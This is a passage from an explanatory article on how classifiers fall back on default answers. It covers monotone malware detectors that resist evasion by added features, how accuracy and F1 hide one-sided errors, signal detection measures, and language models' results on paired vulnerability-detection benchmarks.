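
| Program | s | h | Ordinary logit | Monotone logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| malware | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| the same malware with two harmless features added | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| backup tool that encrypts files | 1 | 3 | −2.5 | 2 |
| malware without any known sign | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The additions in the second row get the malware past the ordinary detector but not the monotone one. No number of further additions would get it past the monotone detector, which gives none of them a negative weight. The third row shows a drawback of the monotone detector, which raises a false alarm on the backup tool. The ordinary detector classifies the tool as harmless because of its other features. The monotone detector's developer could prevent the false alarm by lowering the weight of the suspicious feature, but the detector would then also miss the malware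 in the first row.

*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) describes a type of rule that a monotone detector cannot learn, such as "malicious if A and B are present and C is not". Such a rule may be accurate on ordinary programs, but an attacker can defeat it by adding C.

As with Stay-Positive, the bias term has to be negative, so "benign" is the answer for a program without any features.

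### The non-negative networks of 2018

Fleshman and colleagues applied the constraint to MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of a program. When they added content to 1,000 malicious files, 95.4% got past the ordinary network and 0.6% got past the non-negative one. On unaltered files, the constraint lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4%. Nearly all of this loss was missed malware, as the share of malware caught fell from 97.2% to 88.8% while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 91%.

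Forbidding negative weights in Kouzemtchenko's network for Android apps raised false alarms from 21 to 75 per 10,000 harmless apps, while the share of malware it missed stayed at 6.29%. The share of malware that could evade it through added features fell from 96.7% to zero. A softer version, which penalised negative weights without forbidding them, did worse on every measure.

The 0.6% of files that got past the non-negative MalConv did so because of how it handled padding. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length, and it had learned to treat the padding as a slight sign of malware, probably because the malicious files in its training data were smaller on average. New content replaced some of the padding, so adding something to a file also removed a feature.

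Other researchers later found more ways past the network. In *MAL2GCN*, Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022) trace the weakness to the network's first step, which looks up each byte in a table of numbers and is not monotone, whatever the signs of the weights that follow. They built a different detector that reads a graph of a program's functions and the calls between them. They tested it on 2,000 altered versions of one malicious program.

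| Layers without negative weights | Altered versions detected |
|---|---|
| none | 40.05% |
| only the final classifier | 8.55% |
| only the layers that read the graph | 98.85% |
| all | 100% |

Constraining only the final classifier was worse than constraining nothing. With all layers constrained, accuracy on ordinary files fell only from 97.4% to 96.4%. All the altered versions came from the same source code, so the percentages are weak evidence about malware in general.

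Other detectors have the same gap. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, removed negative weights from only the output layer of a network for Android apps, and their strongest attack still succeeded every time. The earlier layers could still use harmless features to switch off suspicious ones. Stay-Positive also constrains only the last layer. It can reduce the influence of false signs a detector has learned by accident, but it doesn't guarantee protection against someone who deliberately looks for them.

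### Why robust detectors are monotone

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, call a detector robust if no change available to an attacker can turn its verdict from "malicious" to "benign". They first show that a monotone classifier is robust if the attacker cannot lower any of its features. This condition can fail because adding content to a file can lower some features, such as the share of the file made up of a particular byte.

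They then prove the converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier with re-coded features. The simplest way to see this is to use the robust detector's own verdict as the new feature, with 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "benign". The attacker cannot lower this feature, since that is what robustness means, and the rule "malicious if the feature is 1" is monotone. (The published proof ranks programs by their scores, which strictly requires that the attacker cannot lower the score either. Using the verdict avoids this extra condition.)

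So a developer who wants this kind of robustness needs a monotone detector in some form. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find suitable features or an estimate of the detector's accuracy. Sometimes the re-coding is easy. For example, if an attacker can replace one system call with an equivalent one, the developer can use the combined count of both calls, which doesn't fall when one replaces the other.

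The experimental results depended heavily on the choice of features. Gimenez and colleagues picked 40 features that are hard to lower and trained a monotone network on them. No attack succeeded, but the AUC was only 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for an unconstrained network. They then used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, many of which an attacker can lower. The monotone network's AUC rose to 87.4%, but only 71.5% of the malware in the test remained detectable under every attack, compared with 82.0% for the unconstrained network. A monotone classifier therefore offers no protection if the attacker can lower its inputs.

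Choosing good features can also help without the constraint. When the researchers removed every EMBER feature whose value a set of recorded attacks had lowered, an ordinary random forest had an AUC of 95.2% and withstood all the attacks they tried, but it has no guarantee against other attacks.

### Making the guarantee cheaper

Herzog and colleagues reduced this drawback by changing how a detector combines its evidence. Their system, MalSets, describes an Android app by a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. A network turns each string into 200 non-negative numbers. MalSets keeps the highest value at each of the 200 positions across all strings, then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding another string can raise a maximum but never lower it. The older design mi-Net, which passed Raff and Holt's test, uses the same principle.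 The network that reads the individual strings can use negative weights because it processes each string separately.

The test covered 30 months of Google Play apps, about a tenth of them malware. Every month, the researchers updated each detector with 400 newly labelled apps. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Type of detector | F1 without constraint | F1 when monotone | Relative loss |
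|---|---|---|---|
| linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| gradient-boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| ordinary network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

None of the five attacks in the study ever succeeded against a monotone detector. On unaltered apps, the monotone version of MalSets did slightly better than the unconstrained ordinary network, but almost ten points worse than unconstrained MalSets.

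That version lost its lead under attack. In one experiment, the attacker altered all malware every month, and some of the altered apps ended up among the newly labelled training examples. The unconstrained version's F1 score fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the apps from being selected for labelling. MalSets stayed at 38.4 in both cases. The guarantee lowers F1 by about ten points when nobody is attacking and raises it by two to eight under constant attack.

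### Threats without a known sign

These detectors miss any threat that shows none of the signs they have learned, like the malware in the last row of the earlier example. Herzog and colleagues concede this. If a malicious program differs from harmless ones only by lacking some of their features, a monotone detector has to score the harmless ones at least as high, so it cannot flag the malware without flagging them too.

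How often this happens depends on which features the detector can use. It affected 32% of the malware in their data when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but 3% when it could read every string. Much of the problem therefore came from the feature list rather than the default. However, a detector that can read a string may still not identify it as suspicious. In the test period, 85% of the distinct strings had never appeared in the training year, and MalSets can only assess a new string by its similarity to strings it was trained on.

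An unconstrained detector might catch some of these threats because they lack the usual marks of harmless software. In effect, it would use the rule "malicious unless recognised as harmless". This rule is safe if attackers cannot forge the marks, as with a trusted publisher's cryptographic signature, but not if the marks are words or permissions that anyone can copy.

Fleshman and colleagues suggest using the unconstrained detector normally and switching to the monotone one when there are signs of an attack. They did not test this arrangement, and it would depend on noticing the attack in time. Even a perfect monotone detector would fail against an attacker who can remove or disguise the malicious features without breaking the program, which Herzog and colleagues describe as an open problem.

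### Weighing the two errors

The right default also depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an input is positive when the detector finds no evidence in it, C_m the cost of a miss and C_f the cost of a false alarm. Answering "positive" by default costs (1 − p)C_f on average, and answering "negative" costs pC_m. The positive class is therefore the better default if

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

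If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the positive class should be the default when its probability, p, exceeds 9%. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, p has to exceed 91%. Fleshman and colleagues note that makers of security software usually want few false alarms because blocking legitimate programs disrupts their customers' work. For them, "benign" is a sensible default even if some malware gets through. A newsroom that checks pictures before publication may prefer the opposite default, since it can ask the photographer for the original file.

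The probability p is the share of positives among inputs in which the detector finds nothing, not among all inputs. It rises when a new generator or a new kind of malware becomes common, so a default that was right when the developers chose it can become wrong even if the detector doesn't change.

The results for SimLBR show how much the rarity of fakes matters. If 1% of 10,000 images were fake and the detector did as well on them as it did on Chameleon, blending would help a detector trained on ProGAN catch about 69 more fakes but cause about 820 more false alarms, or 12 for each additional fake. A detector trained on Stable Diffusion would catch only four more fakes and raise about 670 more false alarms, or roughly 170 for each. If half of the images were fake, the ratios would be about 0.1 and 1.7. Blending can thus be clearly worthwhile on a site full of generated images but a nuisance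 in a press archive, where fakes are rare.

A detector can also leave a case undecided and pass it to a person. This is worthwhile if the check costs less than the better of the two guesses, whose expected cost is the smaller of pC_m and (1 − p)C_f. But low confidence is an unreliable way to pick out these cases. In the one-feature model, a one-sided detector can assign the same confidence to an input in which it detects nothing as to a typical member of its default class.

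## How do accuracy and F1 hide a default?

Developers usually compare classifiers by a single number, most often accuracy or F1. Both can be high for a model that misses every positive of a certain kind. If π is the share of positives in the test set, R₊ the recall on positives and R₋ the recall on negatives, then

accuracy = πR₊ + (1 − π)R₋

Accuracy is a weighted average of the two per-class recalls, and the make-up of the test set determines the weights.

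### Errors that disappear in an average

Unequal class sizes are the best-known problem. If 5% of the items are positive, R₊ contributes only a twentieth of the weight in accuracy. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026), in *MIRROR*, trained a network to look for 14 findings in chest X-rays. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it did not report 11 of them in any of 12,000 test images. One of the 11 was an enlarged heart, which was present in 2.7% of the images, so the network was 97.3% accurate on this finding without ever detecting it. Its scores still contained useful information, with an AUC of 83% for this finding.

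Accuracy can hide a default even when the classes are equal in size, because it is then the average of the two recalls and doesn't show how far apart they are. The ProGAN detector's recalls of 99.61% and 3.05% average 51.33%, about the same as a coin toss. The average also doesn't show which class a model favors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models that had to decide whether a request required an external tool. Their average recalls were 65% and 64%, but the first model rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the second called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

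Even reporting recall separately for each class can hide a default if the test set contains few inputs on which the intended rule and the learned rule differ. Suppose a test set has 500 positives and 500 negatives, and 470 of the positives carry a familiar sign while 30 do not. A model that checks only for the sign misses all 30, but if it makes no other errors, its accuracy is still 97%, its recall on positives is 94% and its recall on negatives is 100%. If a new generator or a new kind of malware produced only positives without the sign, accuracy on a balanced test would fall to 50%. The law firm's test contracts are the extreme case, because they include no inputs on which the two rules disagree.

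### F1 and the habit of flagging

With TP for correctly flagged items, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, the formula for F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 formula leaves out the negatives that a model labels correctly. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls this omission a fatal flaw when both kinds of error matter.

The effect is easiest to see in a model that ignores its input and flags each item with probability p. In a balanced test set of N items, the expected counts are

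TP = pN/2, FP = pN/2, FN = (1 − p)N/2

Putting these into the formula gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + 2p)

When half the items in a test set are positive, a model that flags a tenth of the items at random has an F1 of about 0.17. Flagging half of them at random gives 0.50, and flagging all of them gives 0.67. F1 rises as the model flags more items, even though the model can't tell positive items from negative ones.

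*Detection of Topological Materials with Machine Learning* (2019) gives the general formula, 2pq/(p + q), where q is the share of positives. Flagging everything sets p to 1, so the F1 is 2q/(1 + q), which rises as positives become more common. In *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 79 fake and 21 real images, always answering "fake" gives 79% accuracy and an F1 of 0.88.

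Tuning a model for F1 can also create a default. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a classifier gives every item the same score, it maximises its expected F1 by labelling them all positive. So a developer who chooses the threshold by F1 may make "positive" the default when the model has learned nothing useful.

Gushchin and colleagues retrained a set of image detectors and computed F1 on their hardest unprocessed images as if both classes were the same size. The average was 0.51, while flagging every image as fake would score 0.67. EFFORT came second with 0.68, although it called 59% of the real images fake. DMID came only fifth with 0.63, although it had the highest AUC (92%) and flagged fewer than 1% of the real images. These scores and the shares of real images flagged imply that EFFORT caught roughly 82% of the fakes and DMID roughly 46%. The difference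 between the share of fakes flagged and the share of real images flagged was thus about 23 percentage points for EFFORT and 45 for DMID.

A default to "negative" lowers F1, and a model that flags nothing has an F1 of zero. But the score depends on which class counts as positive. On a balanced set, a detector that always answers "real" has an F1 of 0 if "fake" is the positive class and 0.67 if "real" is.

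### Separating the evidence from the threshold

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people detect faint signals. It describes a detector by two numbers, one for how well it separates the classes and one for how far its threshold favours one answer. Let H be the hit rate, which is the recall on positives, and FA the false-alarm rate, which is the share of negatives that the model flags. Then discriminability d′ and criterion c are

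d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.848) ≈ 1.03. The formulas assume the model's scores follow a normal curve of the same width in each class. The measure d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. A positive c means the model leans towards predicting "negative".

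Two models each have a d′ of 2.05. The balanced model labels 84.8% of each class correctly, so its c is 0. The leaning model labels 50% of the positives and 98% of the negatives correctly. Its z values are 0 and −2.05, which give the same d′ but a c of 1.03. The table below compares the models on a test set with classes of equal size and on one with 95% negatives. The Matthews coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between a model's answers and the correct labels.

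| Measure | Share of positives in the test set | Balanced model | Leaning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | any | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| average of the two recalls | any | 84.8% | 74.0% |
| lower of the two recalls | any | 84.8% | 50.0% |
| accuracy | 50% | 84.8% | 74.0% |
| accuracy | 5% | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| F1 | 50% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| F1 | 5% | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| MCC | 50% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| MCC | 5% | 0.39 | 0.51 |

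When positives are rare, the leaning model is almost eleven points more accurate, although it misses half of them. It is only 0.6 points more accurate than always answering "negative". If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the leaning model is the better choice for such data. Accuracy would peak at 96.0% with an even stronger lean, at a c of about 1.43, where the model would catch only 34% of the positives. Accuracy becomes misleading when misses are worse than false alarms, or when positives are more common in use than in the test.

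The two models have the same AUC because the AUC depends only on d′ under these assumptions. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies how language models judge whether a text was written by AI, therefore calculates d′ from the AUC, as √2 · z(AUC). It applies a small correction to the hit and false-alarm rates before calculating the criterion, because both rates are zero for a model that never flags anything, and z(0) is infinite.

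The two numbers also have limits. Dong and colleagues point out that c depends on the mix of examples in a benchmark, so a c of 0.5 does not mean the same thing on every test. A change to a model can also affect both numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models in 168,000 trials and found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, shifted the criterion and also raised the AUC.

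### What the other measures show

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls and does not depend on the class shares, so a model that always gives the same answer scores only 50%, even when its ordinary accuracy is high. But random guessing also scores about 50%, so balanced accuracy does not distinguish the two. It also does not show how many of the flagged items are false positives. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) describes a case with a balanced accuracy of 83% in which only a quarter of the flagged items were positive. Similarly, if 5% of the items are positive, only about 23% of those flagged by the balanced model in the table would be correct.

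The right measure depends on what the classifier is for. Collot and colleagues compare two automated judges that look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. Judge A finds 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B finds 47 and raises 69. B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and slightly higher F1 (0.47 against 0.45), but A has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). A judge that never reported a violation would have an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either.

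Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want to compare how often different AI models break the rules. The difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by R₊ + R₋ − 1, which is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B. Someone who has to act on each report might prefer B, because A makes 16 fewer misses but raises 64 more false alarms. For that person, A is better only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

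The simplest way to detect a strong lean toward one class is to check the lower of the two recalls. It is 0% for a classifier that always gives the same answer and 50% for one that guesses by coin toss, while balanced accuracy is 50% for both. A low value does not show whether the model lacks evidence or has a badly placed threshold.

The Matthews coefficient uses all four counts, including TN, the negatives that the model labels correctly:

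MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

When a model always gives the same answer, the coefficient's numerator and denominator are both zero. Researchers then set the coefficient to 0 by convention. *M-ArtAgent* (2026) does this for a model that always answers "yes", which has an F1 of 0.67 on the same balanced test. Unlike balanced accuracy, the coefficient takes into account the share of alarms that are correct, but it also changes with the class shares. In the table, the balanced model has the higher coefficient on the balanced test but the lower one when positives are rare.

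The AUC, as *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) explains, is the area under the curve formed by plotting recall on positives against the results for negatives at every possible threshold. It does not show which threshold to use. LASTED, one of the detectors that Gushchin and colleagues retrained, had an AUC of 81% but caught only 12% of the fakes, because it scored nearly all images, real and fake, below the threshold. Deshmukh and colleagues likewise found several detectors that ranked images well but made poor decisions at the thresholds they came with.

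Chicco and Jurman (2023) argue that the Matthews coefficient should replace the AUC as the standard measure, while *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* defends the AUC, partly because it does not vary with the class shares. The two measures are useful together for finding a default. Unless the classes are extremely unequal, a high AUC with a low Matthews coefficient suggests a badly placed threshold, which a developer can move. If both are low, the scores contain little evidence about the class.

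These measures can all miss a small group of positives that lack the usual sign. In the example with 30 such positives, the model scores the other 470 above all the negatives and gives the 30 the same score as the negatives. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 94% + 6%/2 = 97%. Balanced accuracy is also 97%, the lower of the two classes' recalls is 94%, and the Matthews coefficient is 0.94. But the AUC for just the 30 positives and the negatives is 50%, and no threshold can separate them.

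### Misconceptions behind correct answers

A system that gives feedback on schoolwork has this problem when a pupil reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. For example, a pupil may calculate (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and putting a minus sign in front "since there are negatives". The result, −3, is correct, but the same method gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

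Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *The Correct Answer Trap*, tested whether language models notice such cases. They used 20,964 responses to 15 multiple-choice questions from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Each response included the pupil's explanation, which averaged 16 words. Of the 3,702 responses in the test set, 2,221 were correct with sound reasoning, 61 were correct with a misconception, and the remaining 1,420 were wrong with a misconception.

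The study compared BERT, a small language model from 2018 that was retrained for the task, with two newer models that can reason before they answer. The newer models received instructions but no training on these data. They could also answer "needs clarification", which the table does not count as a detection.

| Model | Misconceptions found behind correct answers | Misconceptions found behind wrong answers | Sound reasoning flagged as a misconception |
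|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 83.0% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.6% | 87.8% | 18.0% |

BERT missed 26 of the 61 hidden misconceptions, but this barely lowers its scores on the usual measures. Counting every misconception as positive, its accuracy works out at about 98.9% and its F1 at 0.99, with recall of about 98% on positives and 99% on negatives. A rule that ignores the explanation and flags every wrong answer would be 98.4% accurate, with an F1 of 0.98. BERT clearly does more than apply that rule, since it finds more than half of the hidden misconceptions, but even a perfect classifier would beat the rule by only about 1.6 percentage points in accuracy and 0.02 in F1.

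In their companion paper, *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Imran and Bulathwela examined what the models relied on using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output. The pupil's answer received 1.19 times as much weight as the explanation when a model missed a hidden misconception, and 0.68 times as much when it found the misconception. This fits a one-sided rule that treats a wrong answer as the sign of a misconception and "sound" as the default. However, they call the analysis exploratory, and it shows a correlation. Changing the answer while leaving the explanation alone would be a more direct test.

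Imran and Bulathwela tried five common remedies:

- showing the model the rare cases more often
- adding artificial training examples
- focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model finds difficult
- a design that reads the parts of a response together
- rewording the task as a question of whether one text follows from another

All five results fell within the 95% confidence interval for BERT's original result (44.5% to 69.4%). So none of the remedies solved the problem, but with only 61 cases, a ten-point improvement could have gone unnoticed.

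The reasoning models found more of the hidden misconceptions but also flagged far more sound explanations. On responses with correct answers, BERT has a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of 1.1, while Gemma has a d′ of about 1.9 and a c close to 0. Judging by d′, Gemma is no better than BERT at separating the two groups, and it detects more misconceptions mainly because it flags more readily. This comparison is uncertain because it assumes that both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width. BERT may give the same scores to sound reasoning and to the misconceptions it misses, in which case lowering its threshold would not help. We can't tell from the published figures, which cover only one threshold per model.

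Gemma's false alarms would be a serious burden for teachers. Imran and Bulathwela calculate that only 10.9% of its alarms would be correct "at 1.6% prevalence", or about one in nine. But if 1.6% of the assessed responses contained a hidden misconception, the share of correct alarms would be

0.836 × 0.016 / (0.836 × 0.016 + 0.18 × 0.984) ≈ 7%

The 1.6% prevalence is a share of all responses, including wrong answers, which the answer key can filter out. Among the correct answers in the test set, the prevalence is 61 out of 2,282, or 2.7%, which gives a predictive value of about 11%. The reported predictive value is therefore about right for the intended use, but the prevalence quoted with it has the wrong denominator.

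The companion paper reports 4.3 false alarms per detection for Gemini, which it tested with simpler instructions, but it calculates that figure by taking 1.6% as the share among correct answers. With the share that fits the intended use, the figure would be about 2.7, compared with about 8 for Gemma.

Two of the 15 questions account for 71% of the hidden misconceptions, because a common faulty method happens to give the right answer with the numbers they use. If these two questions used different numbers, the test might contain hardly any hidden misconceptions, and BERT would look almost perfect. The effect also occurs outside pupils' work. On AI-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, Gemini found 93.5% of the reasoning errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right.

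### Worst-group accuracy

Developers who know which sign a model may be relying on can divide the test data by both the label and the sign. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) defines groups this way and calls the lowest accuracy in any group the worst-group accuracy. In the Eedi test, BERT's accuracy is 99.3% for sound reasoning with a correct answer, 100% for misconceptions with a wrong answer and 57.4% for misconceptions with a correct answer. The last figure is the worst-group accuracy, and it is more than 40 points below the overall accuracy.

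Researchers often test remedies on Waterbirds, an image set where most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), an ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%. Kumar slightly altered the training images and looked for those whose predicted label changed, on the theory that a network fits exceptions to its main rule less firmly. Giving these images more influence in training raised the worst-group accuracy to 80.8% without background labels. With such labels, it reached 85.8%.

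Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several correction methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* and found that many depend on group labels that are rarely available. Validation sets also contained too few examples from the smallest groups to choose reliably between models. If a group has ten examples, a single error changes its accuracy by ten percentage points.

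Overall accuracy can also hide failures on a large group of examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell chest X-rays with a medical finding from those without one, and tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Models that were more accurate on familiar images were usually more accurate on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 new images, the correlation was −0.60. The researchers had searched for such a subset, so its existence alone would be weak evidence, but the result also held for models not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. So for most of the new images, choosing the model with the best accuracy on familiar images tended to mean choosing a worse one.

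## Do language models have default answers when they classify?

Many programmers now use language models to look for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that attackers can exploit. Defaults are easy to see in this task because each vulnerable function (a named block of code that does one job) can be paired with its repaired version, which usually differs by only a few lines. A detector that answers "vulnerable" for both versions has missed the repair.

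### The paired test

PrimeVul, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, introduced a test with 435 pairs, each consisting of a vulnerable function and the same function after such a repair. The model is normally given one function at a time and isn't told that the function has a counterpart. It gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) compares detectors with a null model that ignores the code and flags each function independently with the same probability p. The null model therefore flags both versions of a pair with probability p², and the probabilities of the other outcomes are calculated in the same way.

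| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Repaired version | Null model | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | flagged | cleared | p(1 − p) | 25% | 9% |
| both flagged | flagged | flagged | p² | 25% | 81% |
| both cleared | cleared | cleared | (1 − p)² | 25% | 1% |
| reversed | cleared | flagged | p(1 − p) | 25% | 9% |

The null model gets at most a quarter of the pairs right, when p is 1/2. Whatever p is, it reverses as many pairs as it gets right, so Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. This gives the null model a net score of zero.

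The net score also has a simpler meaning. Recall on vulnerable functions is the share of correct pairs plus the share with both versions flagged. The false-alarm rate is the share with both flagged plus the share reversed. Subtracting one from the other leaves

recall − false-alarm rate = correct − reversed = net score

Since half the functions are vulnerable, accuracy is (1 + net score)/2, so a net score of 0.20 means 60% accuracy. The net score can therefore be calculated without knowing which functions are paired. The pairs are still useful because they give both classes nearly the same text, so a detector can't score well by recognising a project or a programmer's style, as it might if the safe functions came from somewhere else.

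### Sixty-eight models on the same pairs

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models through online services on six sets of pairs. Five sets were already published, and they assembled the sixth, with 5,705 pairs, from several sources. They also ran 61 open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs from the sixth set. Every model had to begin its answer with the verdict "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". Each model classified every function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

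Across the 42 combinations of seven models and six sets, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions. Its correlation with the share of correct pairs was only 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.46. This roughly follows from the F1 formula, since flagging every function in a balanced test gives an F1 of 0.67. The table shows results for some of the models on the 1,000 pairs and omits a few pairs without a clear verdict.

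| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.217 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.158 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.095 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.092 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.068 | 0.52 |
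| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.026 | 0.61 |
| DeepHat-V1-7B | 0.5% | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.003 | 0.67 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 2.2% | 1.2% | 95.2% | 1.3% | 0.009 | 0.06 |

DeepHat, a small model trained for security work, flags almost everything and has the same F1 as Grok, which gets a quarter of the pairs right. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Coder get about the same share right, but GPT-5.2 flags both versions of most pairs, while Qwen3-Coder most often clears both. On the other five sets, Qwen3-Coder clears both even more often, in up to 73% of pairs.

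Counting reversed pairs also changes how the models rank. Qwen3-8B, with only 8 billion parameters, gets more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8. But it reverses 11.2% of the pairs, while Opus reverses 1.9%, so Opus has the higher net score.

For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval of the net score includes zero. All 37 are open models, and their flag rates range from 3% to 100%. Thirty models have a net score clearly above zero, between 0.03 and 0.22, and one has a score slightly below zero. Size alone does not explain the differences. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, has a net score of 0.205, close to Grok's, while seven models trained for security work all scored between −0.03 and 0.04.

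The scores rank the models only roughly. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared neighbouring models on each of the six sets and found a statistically significant difference in only three of the 36 pairs. They did not measure how well people do on these functions. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, so nobody could classify them correctly from the function alone.

Their conclusion that a score for single functions measures the flag rate more than the model's ability is true of F1, but not of all such scores. On balanced pairs, accuracy contains the same information as the net score. GPT-5.2's accuracy works out at 54.6% and Claude Opus 4.8's at 57.9%, so Claude Opus 4.8 ranks higher on accuracy, while GPT-5.2 ranks higher on F1.

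### Verdicts that follow the shared text

The null model flags every function with the same probability. Real models, by contrast, tend to give both versions of a pair the same answer. For 64 of the 68 models, this happened more often than chance would explain if the two answers were independent. Three of the other four flagged nearly every function, so the test could not have found any dependence in them.

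A small extension of the null model explains the pattern. Suppose that a detector ignores the repair but reacts to the rest of the function, so that each pair has its own probability of being flagged. Let p be the average of these probabilities and V their variance, a measure of how much they differ between pairs. The expected shares become

both flagged = p² + V

both cleared = (1 − p)² + V

correct = reversed = p(1 − p) − V

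A detector might flag every function that copies data from one part of memory to another. If both versions copy data this way in half of the pairs, and neither does in the rest, the detector flags both versions in the first group and clears both in the second. It gets no pair right and reverses none, so its net score is still zero.

For the median model, the share of pairs with both versions flagged was 5.5 percentage points above p², where p is the model's overall flag rate. The share with both cleared was also 5.5 points above (1 − p)², but this is the same finding, because the two differences are always equal when p is defined this way. For Claude Opus 4.8, the difference was 13.5 points.

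Cichoń and Dmitruk infer that the text common to both versions determines the verdicts. For most of the 37 models with a net score near zero, this fairly describes what the verdicts have in common, although chance also plays a part. The inference is too strong for the others. Grok answered the two versions differently in 29% of the pairs, and it was right in most of those cases.

The study does not identify which features of the shared text matter. One possibility is a one-sided rule that flags risky operations and ignores safeguards. Many repairs add a check and leave the risky operation in place, so such a rule would flag both versions. It would also clear both versions of a function whose flaw does not involve a familiar risky operation.

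### What a probe finds in the activations

A model may compute something about the repair without using it in its answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk looked for such information with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that calculate a weighted sum of a model's activations. They averaged the activations over each function and tested the probes on software projects the probes had not been trained on.

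A probe got a pair right if it gave the vulnerable version the higher score, whatever the threshold, so guessing would get 50%. For six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the probes got 81% to 82% of the pairs right. The same models' written verdicts got 50% to 57% right, with ties counted as half. Another method, which trains an add-on to answer questions about a model's activations, got 43% to 52%.

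The vulnerable version can often be recognised without understanding the code. The repaired version is longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so always calling the shorter version vulnerable would beat every probe. (The paper also gives 91% for this rule.) Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore used different groups of pairs to compare the probes with a classifier based only on counts of the names and symbols in the code.

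| Pairs | Probes on 67 models | Counts of names and symbols |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 | 76% to 83% | 73% |
| 564 whose versions differ in length by less than 5% | 72% to 83%, median 78% | 64% |
| 125 in which the repair made the function shorter | 41% to 64%, median 55% | 45% |

Length does not explain the result in the second row. But the third row suggests that the probes recognise code typical of repairs, such as a check that data fits into the memory reserved for it. If so, the probes themselves use something like a reversed rule, "vulnerable unless the function contains such code". Such a rule works for flaws that consist of a missing check but not for flaws that a programmer repairs by deleting code.

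A probe can decode a signal that the model does not use. The probe learns its weights from labelled pairs, but the model may have computed the same features for another purpose, such as predicting the next line of code. Those features may have little effect on the verdict, or other features may outweigh them. To find out, researchers would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the verdict changes, which Cichoń and Dmitruk did not do. They also did not train probes on a network with random weights, which would show how much of the signal comes from the text itself.

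### A default that changes with the question

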